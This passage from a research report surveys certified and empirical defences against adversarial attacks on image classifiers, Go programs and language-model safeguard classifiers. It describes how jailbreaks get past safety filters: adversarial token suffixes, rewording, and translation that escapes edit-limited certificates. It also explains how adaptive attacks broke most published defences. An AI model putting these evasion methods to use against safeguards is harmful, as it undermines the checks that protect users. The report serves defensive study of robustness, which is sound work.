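For example, let σ be 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and let p be 0.99. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A change of length 1 can alter ten pixels by 80 brightness steps out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps. But a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 colour image alters each by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.0030. That is about 0.76 of one brightness step, which nobody would notice.

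A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the cautious lower bound on p is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

The method is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Labelling a photograph without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but in 12% of cases the vote was too close and the system abstained. An attacker can also force abstentions with changes slightly smaller than R. When the system abstained, a safeguard would have to either block the input, which would cause more false positives, or let it through, which attackers could exploit.

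### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Smoothing only needs a base classifier that is accurate on noisy images, so it benefits from progress in ordinary image models. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, to remove the noise from each copy, then labelled the result with an existing classifier. Without training anything new for ImageNet, they raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 14 percentage points over the previous best.

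*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to set the amount of noise for each image. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no noise and builds the guarantee into the network's layers. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on unattacked images in brackets.

| Work | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
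| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% (74.0%) | 48.0% (74.0%) | 17.0% (74.0%) |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | – | 22.4% (41.0%) | – |

The first two rows use the best noise level for each radius, while Sun and colleagues use one system for all three radii. They report gains of up to 17% on ImageNet over an earlier method that also adapts the noise. In their tests, however, a fixed-noise model did better than their system at radius 0.5 (64.4%) and radius 1.0 (52.4%). That model scored 74.4% on unattacked images but certified nothing at radius 2.0.

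Certified accuracy has risen similarly on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Between 2019 and 2022, it went from 43% to 65.5% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 35.5% at radius 1.0. The same models' accuracy on unattacked pictures went from 66% to 91.2% for those measured at radius 0.5, and from 66% to 81.5% for those measured at radius 1.0. The largest LipNeXt model for CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42, with 92.7% accuracy on unattacked pictures.

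Recent work has also reduced the computation needed. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single model to do the cleaning and labelling together. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues, averaged across radii, and it used about one eighty-fifth of the computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a way to replace much of the sampling with calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

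Most of the improvement has come at small radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues reached 13.1% certified accuracy (60.0% on unattacked images), compared with 12% (44%) in 2019. The best specialised method in their comparison reached 23.4% (49.8%). Certification also still reduces ordinary accuracy. The classifier they used scores 88.6% on ImageNet without smoothing, but 82.8% in the version they certified at radius 0.5.

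### Small changes to every pixel

These radii measure the total length of a change, whereas much research on attacks limits the change to each number in the image, for instance to 4 brightness steps out of 255. An attacker who changes every number in a 224×224 colour image by 4 steps makes a change of length 4/255 × 388, or about 6.1. With p at 0.99, smoothing could cover this only if σ were about 2.6. Noise with a standard deviation 2.6 times the full range from black to white would make almost every photograph unrecognisable.

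In general, a certificate of radius R for total length gives a guarantee of R/√d for each number, where d is how many numbers the input contains. Noise with a different shape might seem a way out. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives the best shape for each kind of change, at least for inputs that the smoothed classifier only just gets right. But Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the choice of shape can't help much here. They measured a change with components c₁ to c_d by the formula

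(|c₁|ᵏ + … + |c_d|ᵏ)^(1/k).

The ℓ_k norm measures the size of a change to an input. At k = 2 it is the ordinary length, and as k grows it approaches the largest change to any single number. For k above 2 and a broad family of noise distributions, the largest radius that adding noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/k), where d is the number of numbers in the input. When size is measured by the largest single change, this rate is 1/√d, which Gaussian noise already achieves.

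Extra pixels do not always weaken the guarantee, though, because a larger picture can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues show that if a picture has twice the width and height, a classifier can average each block of four pixels and use twice the σ, which doubles R. The picture has four times as many numbers, so √d also doubles, and the guarantee for each number stays the same. The guarantee does weaken if the classifier depends on fine detail that averaging would destroy.

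### Guarantees without sampling

Bound propagation handles changes to every pixel directly. It starts with the range that each pixel value could have after an attack, then calculates the possible range of every value in the network, one layer at a time. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the limit can change the answer. Bound propagation also avoids the small chance of a wrong certificate that comes with smoothing.

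The ranges become too wide. Suppose two units in a network both hold the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a calculation that keeps only the two ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width can build up over many layers until the final range is useless. More careful versions track some of the relationships between units, which takes more computation. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, none of these methods worked on networks good enough for ImageNet, and exact methods, which find an error whenever one exists, had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units. In 2025, Sun and colleagues still described methods with exact guarantees as scaling poorly.

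LipNeXt is an exception in size, since Hu and colleagues scaled it to two billion parameters. They constrain each layer so that it can never increase the distance between two inputs, which means the whole network can't either. If a yes-or-no score is 0.8 above the boundary, no change to the input smaller than 0.8 can push it across. One pass through the network gives both the answer and the certificate. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose to 22.4%, from 14.2% for an earlier network of this type, and accuracy on unattacked images rose to 41.0% from 18.8%. Smoothing still achieves much higher certified accuracy at that radius.

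### Certificates for text

Safeguard classifiers take text as input, and an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can change a pixel's brightness. Certificates for text therefore usually cover a limited number of edits or only certain kinds of edits. Some early ones covered only swaps between words on a fixed list of synonyms. That restriction makes sense when the attacker has to keep a film review looking natural, but someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't care how strange the prompt looks.

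In 2023, automated attacks often left a harmful request intact and added a string of tokens that confused the model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It deletes tokens from a prompt in every way that could undo such an addition, then runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system blocks the request.

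The guarantee holds because erase-and-check tries every deletion of up to d tokens. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request, so if the filter catches the original, erase-and-check also catches every attacked version. Kumar and colleagues could therefore measure certified accuracy by testing the filter on ordinary harmful prompts, without running any attacks. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 such prompts, and a much smaller filter that they trained caught all 120 in its test set. Without erase-and-check, an automated attack that added only 12 tokens reduced the small filter's detection rate to zero.

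The guarantee covers three classes of edit, and the cost rises steeply from one to the next:

- For tokens added at the end of the prompt, the system needs d extra checks. With d at 20, the Llama 2 version correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts, and the small filter passed 98%.
- For one block of tokens inserted anywhere, the number of checks grows roughly as the length of the prompt times d. The small filter took about 0.3 seconds per prompt with d at 30.
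- For separate tokens scattered through the prompt, the system has to try every combination. The small filter took 0.32 seconds with d at 2 and 28 seconds with d at 6. Trying every way to delete exactly 20 tokens from a prompt of 50 would take 47 trillion checks.

Every extra check is also another chance to block a harmless request. If each check wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, independently of the others, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 1,000 checks would block 63%. The errors are not independent, so the true rise would be smaller, but Kumar and colleagues found that the Llama 2 version became less accurate on harmless prompts as the number of checks grew.

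None of the three classes includes attacks that alter the harmful request. If an attacker rewords the request, the original no longer appears among the shortened versions, so the certificate doesn't apply. The filter may still catch the new wording, but only testing can show how often.

Smoothing for text allows some changes to the request. SmoothLLM, one of the first such defences, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It instead assumes only that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from two known attack methods. This is more realistic, but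 the guarantee then depends on how the attacker's chosen method behaves. It would not cover a new method that tolerates altered characters, just as an uncertified defence can be defeated by a new attack.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, instead certify a limited number of changed tokens in one part of the prompt, and treat the rest as fixed. Their method hides random tokens in that part and combines the results from many such copies. To see how hiding tokens can give a guarantee, suppose that part has 100 tokens, the attacker changes 3, and each copy keeps a random 10. The chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

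(90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 73%.

The attacker can influence only the other 27% of votes, so a request that 80% of copies identified as harmful before the attack still has a majority of at least 53%. If each copy kept 50 tokens, the attacker could influence 88% of the votes and there would be no guarantee. A strong certificate requires a model that can judge a request from a few scattered words, and Cheng and colleagues trained theirs to handle the missing words. On Llama 3, their method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while keeping 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. That drop was measured in tests, and the certificate does not guarantee it. The certificate covers only attacks that change up to a permitted number of tokens, and a paraphrase can change nearly all of them.

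Researchers are also trying to certify whole conversations, as in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026).

### Defining the set of attacks

For images, a limit on pixel changes is a convenient stand-in for "looks the same to a person", but it misses many attacks. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that real attackers can also rotate an image, add a patch or pick an unusual photograph, and that in 2023 no effective defence existed against unrestricted changes outside toy problems. Changes within the limit do at least preserve the image's meaning. For example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel has changed by one brightness step.

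The number of edits between two texts doesn't have even this property. "How do I disarm this bomb?" and "How do I arm this bomb?" differ by one word. A classifier that blocks only the second can't be certified against one-word changes at either prompt, because one such change flips its verdict. A French translation of the second question should also be blocked, but it shares almost no words with the original. Any edit limit loose enough to include the translation would also include the first question and a vast number of other harmless texts.

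Erase-and-check avoids part of this problem because its guarantee extends only from harmful prompts to longer prompts that contain them. But those longer prompts can be harmless, as when a teacher pastes in a pupil's alarming question and adds, "Should I report this?" If the filter would flag the question alone, erase-and-check must also block the teacher's prompt, because the proof that makes it secure against attackers applies to that prompt too.

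A safeguard needs a guarantee over all prompts with the same harmful purpose, but nobody has a usable mathematical definition of that set. A rule that could reliably determine whether any given prompt belonged to it, and do so fast enough to use, would already be the classifier that the companies want. Researchers could use a language model to classify which prompts mean the same thing, but the proof would then hold only where the model was correct, and attackers could look for prompts that it misclassified.

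Even a perfect definition would cover only purposes that are clear from the prompt itself, not those that depend on who is asking or what they have asked in other conversations.

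## The record of attacks and defences in computer vision

Most published defences for image classifiers have no mathematical guarantee of robustness, so the only way to test their strength is to try to break them. Researchers have been doing this for more than a decade, so image classification has the longest record of how quickly research makes progress on adversarial robustness.

### The discovery and the first fix

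Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choice. They used an optimisation program to adjust the pixels, penalising larger changes. It succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. In one set of examples, a leading network labelled photographs "ostrich" after changes that people could barely see.

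Random changes did far less damage than deliberate ones. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the deliberately altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can therefore build a substitute and practise on that.

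Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker can move every number slightly in whichever direction raises the score. If the image has 150,528 numbers, every weight has a size of 0.01 and each number moves by 0.007, the score changes by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only 0.03. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like simple sums for the same attack to work. Their attack finds the harmful direction for each number and moves all of them in a single step.

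A one-step attack is fast enough to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by this attack, with the correct labels, which cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They saw the flaw as "an opportunity to fix it", which seemed reasonable a year after its discovery.

However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues later trained networks in the same way and attacked them in several smaller steps. When the attacker could make fairly large changes, the networks had no robustness to this attack, because they had learned to handle only the one-step version.

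### Thirty-two defences and three re-evaluations

By 2017, many researchers had given up on labelling attacked images correctly and were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector. All ten failed against an attacker who knew everything about the detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

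One of the ten detectors worked much like a safeguard classifier, using a second neural network to judge whether each input was an attack. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack to fool both networks, it succeeded every time and needed only slightly larger changes to the images. On small colour photographs, the detector did badly even against attacks that were not designed to evade it, catching 70% of them but also rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures.

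In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined all nine uncertified defences at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of useful feedback, and the researchers beat six of these completely and one partly. Four of the seven ended with a robust accuracy of 0%, although some of those four did better when combined with adversarial training (training on attacked images). The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One, by Mądry and colleagues, kept a robust accuracy of 47%, and the new attacks did not contradict their claims.

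Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took thirteen of these newer defences from three leading conferences and beat all of them. Most of the defences did not improve the accuracy of the model they were supposed to protect. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

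Across the three studies, attackers at least partly beat 30 of 32 defences. They are unlikely to have simply picked weak targets. Carlini and Wagner used the first seven detection papers to appear, Athalye and colleagues covered a whole conference, and Tramèr and colleagues chose defences for variety and reported on every one they chose. All the defences except some of the early detectors had passed review at selective conferences, so peer review evidently did little to screen out false claims of robustness.

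### Why defenders overrated their work

The usual way to attack an image classifier is to follow its gradient. The gradient shows how a small change to each number in the image would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. A defence can stall this search by making the error change too little or too erratically for the gradient to be useful, but the altered images that fool the classifier still exist.

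Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96. Because such a tiny change has no effect on the output, the gradient is zero, and an ordinary attack that relies on the gradient fails. But 105 rounds to 112, so an attacker who is allowed to change each value by 8 can still alter many of the rounded values. They only need another way to find which changes will fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that it was often enough to calculate the gradient as though the rounding, or some similar step, weren't there.

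Other defences added randomness, which changed the gradient's direction on each run. Attackers got around this by averaging the gradient over many runs. Some defences passed the image through so many rounds of processing that the gradient shrank to nothing or became enormous, and attackers rewrote the problem to avoid those rounds.

These defences could look excellent in tests because an attack fails both when it is faulty and when the classifier is robust. Athalye and colleagues listed several ways to tell the two apart. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, since they can replace a cat with a dog, so an attack that fails under these conditions is faulty. An attacker who can see inside the classifier should do at least as well as one who can't, and an attack that takes many small steps should work at least as well as one that takes a single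 large step.

By 2020, most defenders knew to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but they still did it badly. Tramèr and colleagues found that many had reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without redesigning it for their own. Others chose a poor objective for their attack to optimise, so even a perfect search would not have found a misclassified image. The attacks that succeeded were generally simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, and used only well-known tools. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences in the study, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

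Even with better habits, testing can never rule out a successful attack, and the defender is usually the person who least wants to find one.

### Two more recent failures

Nicholas Carlini, who worked on all three re-evaluations, showed in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that researchers were still making the same mistakes. He tested a defence that a top computer-security conference had published earlier that year. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images. When he ran the designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, though an attack should lower it. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

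*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more interesting defence, partly inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye. The defence classifies several blurred and noisy copies of a picture at once, then combines the predictions of different layers of the network in a way that stops any one layer from dominating. The paper reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. With some, it reported 78%, which would have been a record.

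They also argued in the classifier's favour that attacks on it produced changes people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the attacker wanted the label "cat", whereas attacks on most classifiers produce what looks like meaningless noise. This suggested that the classifier had learned to use the same features as people do.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the published code to test a version without adversarial training. The standard set of attacks left it with 61.8% robust accuracy on a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, and a longer search reduced this to 54.0%. Preparing the attack on a copy of the model that took a plain average of the layers' predictions reduced it to 32.6%, and averaging over the random noise and tuning the search reduced it to about 11%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection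 with 100 classes, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. The recognisable changes, though real, were not evidence of much robustness.

The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that let the attack exceed the permitted change. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reported changes up to 20 times the limit and argued that the defence kept some robustness against a correct attack. Zhang and colleagues then published the corrected figures given above. Fort was right that some robustness remained, since an undefended classifier would score about 0%, but it was far less than originally claimed. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program. The re-evaluation did not cover the models behind the 78% figure because they were not public.

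### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is the one uncertified approach that has held up under years of attack. Mądry and colleagues write its goal as

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, and δ is the attacker's change to the image, chosen from a permitted set S. The loss L is high when the network gives the wrong answer, and E is the average over all images. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and in the outer part the defender looks for the weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible on average.

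On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each number in a picture by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of pictures and shift every number by a random amount of up to 8.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If a number is now more than 8 from its original value, bring it back to the limit. Do this seven times.
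3. Adjust the network's weights slightly to lower its loss on the altered pictures, using the correct labels.

For instance, a number that was originally 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing towards higher values, it goes to 105, then 107, then 108, where it stops. The seven attack steps need seven gradient calculations and adjusting the weights needs one more, so training takes about eight times the usual computation.

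The method depends on the attack in step 2 coming close to the worst case, which nobody can check exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and it ended at many different altered pictures with very similar losses. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The similar losses are good evidence for that conclusion but don't prove it.

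Madry et al. (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that was right on 87.3% of ordinary pictures and 45.8% of attacked ones. They called this far from satisfactory, but also wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited others to attack their models. The paper's figure for attacked pictures has hardly changed since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a network from the same paper at 44.04%.

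Adversarial training protects mostly against the kind of attack used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection when changes are measured differently. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists this among the method's main weaknesses.

Safeguard developers also train on attacked inputs, such as the disguised requests that Sharma and colleagues added to their training data. But they have no equivalent of the seven steps, because words don't have gradients that an attacker can follow smoothly from one prompt to the next. The developers therefore can't be confident that their training attacks are anywhere near the worst case. Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained on weak attacks does not resist stronger ones, which was also the problem with the one-step training of 2014.

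### The best scores on CIFAR-10

RobustBench ranks defences on CIFAR-10 at the same limit of 8/255. It tests each defence with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, and also records a lower score if someone finds a better attack. The table gives the highest score reached by the end of each year. The figures up to 2023 come from a copy of the leaderboard that Carlini used as a test question for language models, with defences dated by publication. The last two rows come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

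| Year | Best robust accuracy | Same model on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| To July 2026 | 75.28% | 93.6% |

The score rose by 22 percentage points from 2018 to 2020 and by 9 from 2020 to 2024. Carlini showed a version of this graph in his talk and said that progress had plateaued. He said a straight line through the results up to 2020 would have reached something like 90% by the time of the talk. "Plateaued" is a little too strong, given the gains in 2023 and 2024. Under attack, the best model failed on 56% of pictures in 2018, 34% in 2020 and 25% in 2024. If that share kept falling at the average proportional rate of those six years, it would take about another 24 years to reach 1%.

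Bunzel found no entry on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Researchers may have run out of new methods, or they may equally have moved on to language models. The leaderboard also may not include every result.

Much of the improvement came from more data and larger networks. The 2023 record used 50 million artificial pictures in training, while CIFAR-10 itself contains only 60,000. Accuracy on clean images improved over the same period, so defenders did not gain robustness simply by accepting more ordinary mistakes. Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, however. The best ordinary classifier is right on 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust one. In Bunzel's comparison, robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

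The gaps are larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model scores 44.78% under attack and 75.13% on clean images, while the best ordinary model scores 96.08% on clean images. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit half as large, the most robust model scores 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on clean images.

The best classifier in the world still fails on one picture in four when the attacker makes a change that a five-year-old would ignore. This robust accuracy of 75% would be poor security for most purposes. If the pictures are independent, an attacker who needs only one success and can choose which picture to use has about a 68% chance of finding a vulnerable one among four, and a 94% chance among ten.

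### What carries over to safeguard classifiers

Vision researchers had several advantages that safeguard developers lack. They agreed on the exact set of permitted changes and on the right answer for every picture, which in CIFAR-10 is one of only ten labels. They could also test a defence quickly, because they could use the gradient to search for errors automatically. Carlini said that he could find out in two days whether an image defence worked, but that he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. Even so, the more than nine thousand papers he counted on the image problem had produced very limited progress.

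He worried that research on language models would repeat this history in a worse form, with many claimed defences and no reliable way to find out which ones worked. The record in vision supports him. Capable researchers often misjudged their own defences there, even with a precise definition of success. A safeguard developer's own tests, against attacks the developer thought of, therefore deserve little weight until skilled outsiders have tried to break the system.

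When Adam Gleave asked whether defences might be easier for text than for images, Carlini agreed that they might. An image classifier may take a million continuous numbers as input, while a prompt is perhaps a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary. He thought this difference might make the problem much easier to solve, but wouldn't make solutions easier to check. However, an attacker on text can rewrite the whole prompt.

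The strongest reason to discount the record in vision is that the conditions so heavily favoured the attackers. In most of these studies, they could see every weight of the classifier and faced no penalty for failure. The final attack by Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps and averaged the gradient over as many as 100 random runs at each step, for a total of up to 40,000 calculations per picture. A chatbot user can't see the classifier's gradient and may lose their account long before the 40,000th attempt. Carlini himself suggested that the field might have made its problem too hard by giving attackers so many advantages.

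Mądry and colleagues measured how much an attacker's access to their CIFAR-10 network mattered. The network's accuracy on clean pictures was 87.3%. A seven-step attack reduced this to 50.0% when the attacker could see the network, and to 64.2% when the attacker had to prepare the attack on a separately trained copy. When the copy was a poorer imitation because it had only had ordinary training, the attack had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

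Secrecy did not protect weak defences, however. Carlini and Wagner also beat the detectors without access to their weights, by developing attacks on substitute detectors they had trained in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks which use only a classifier's outputs sometimes work better than ones that follow its gradient. Output-only attacks need many queries, which a company can limit.

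The record is therefore most informative about the no-error bar, which no image classifier has come close to meeting, even on a task as simple as telling cats from dogs. It is much less informative about the cost bar, because these studies measured how often an attack with full access succeeded, and almost never how much skill, time or money an attack would have taken someone who saw only what an ordinary user sees and risked losing their account.

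## Do larger and more capable models become robust?

Many AI safety researchers have assumed that models would become robust as they became more capable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes the underlying hope that attacks work only because today's systems are incompetent, and that a system that understood pictures or text as well as a person would be no easier to fool than a person. If so, the slow progress in making small image classifiers robust would matter little, because each new generation of models could supply a better safeguard.

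Researchers have tested whether larger and more capable models are more robust, using image classifiers, Go programs and language models. Larger models often take more computing power to attack, but they also take more to defend, and attackers gain computing power too. It is therefore more useful to compare how fast the attacker's and defender's computing needs grow.

### Scaling up image classifiers

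Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether computing power alone could solve CIFAR-10, where the best defences reach about 75% robust accuracy. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the resources used. One has the form

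L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the network's loss on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero. E stays, however much the defender spends, although better artificial pictures make it somewhat smaller.

One network designed using the formulas set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy, and another beat the previous record holder with less than a third of its parameters. But even with unlimited perfect training pictures, the predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the compute used to train the record network, so the estimate extrapolates very far, and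 a better training method could change it.

To understand the ceiling, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record network got wrong. The people recognised about 64% of them on average. If they also recognised all the pictures the network got right, their overall score would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because too few of the four could identify the labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of something else. So a change of 8 brightness steps usually doesn't change what a picture shows, but it can when the picture is very small. Without the invalid pictures, the network scored 79.5% and the people 96.5%.

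The ceiling therefore comes partly from a flaw in the test, but that flaw doesn't explain the remaining gap of 17 percentage points. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from three people who worked on the project, and because the attacks targeted the network rather than people.

Scale has helped more on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites AdvXL, a project that adversarially trained a network with about a billion parameters on about 5 billion examples. The network reached 71% robust accuracy, more than 10 percentage points above previous work, but it still fails on more than a quarter of attacked pictures.

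### Superhuman Go programs

Robustness should be unusually easy to achieve in Go. The rules are fixed, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when researchers first attacked it, trains by playing against itself, so it constantly faces an opponent that plays to win. It also plays far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could test KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. However, the attack worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing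 stopped it completely.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it lost to human amateurs. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and used it, without computer help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

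Letting KataGo search further ahead helped only a little. At 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the defender's |
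| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra training on positions with the ring trick | 92% with a variant of the ring | 8% |
| Same defence | 91% with an unrelated trick | 6% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 90% with a variant of the ring | 26% |
| Same defence | 81% with another variant | under 5% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% with a variant of the ring | – |

Both kinds of extra training worked well against the original adversary, and the first stopped it completely. But they failed against variants of the ring because KataGo did not learn the general idea. To a human player, these variants are much the same and equally easy to defend against. The third defence ruled out the explanation that the weakness came from the type of network that most Go programs use.

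The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The adversary that won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps per move won only 4% when it used 4,096. The adversary that had used 26% of the defender's compute still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

These experiments are strong evidence that superhuman skill alone does not make a system robust. They are weaker evidence about what an ordinary chatbot user could do, because the adversaries could play unlimited games against a copy that never changed. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Building that collection would take a lot of compute, since in their alternating rounds finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

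### Language models as classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied models much closer to safeguard classifiers. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. They then used automated attacks to add a short string of tokens to each text, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

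Size alone was an unreliable defence. In classifying film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. But in detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to identify the longer of two words.

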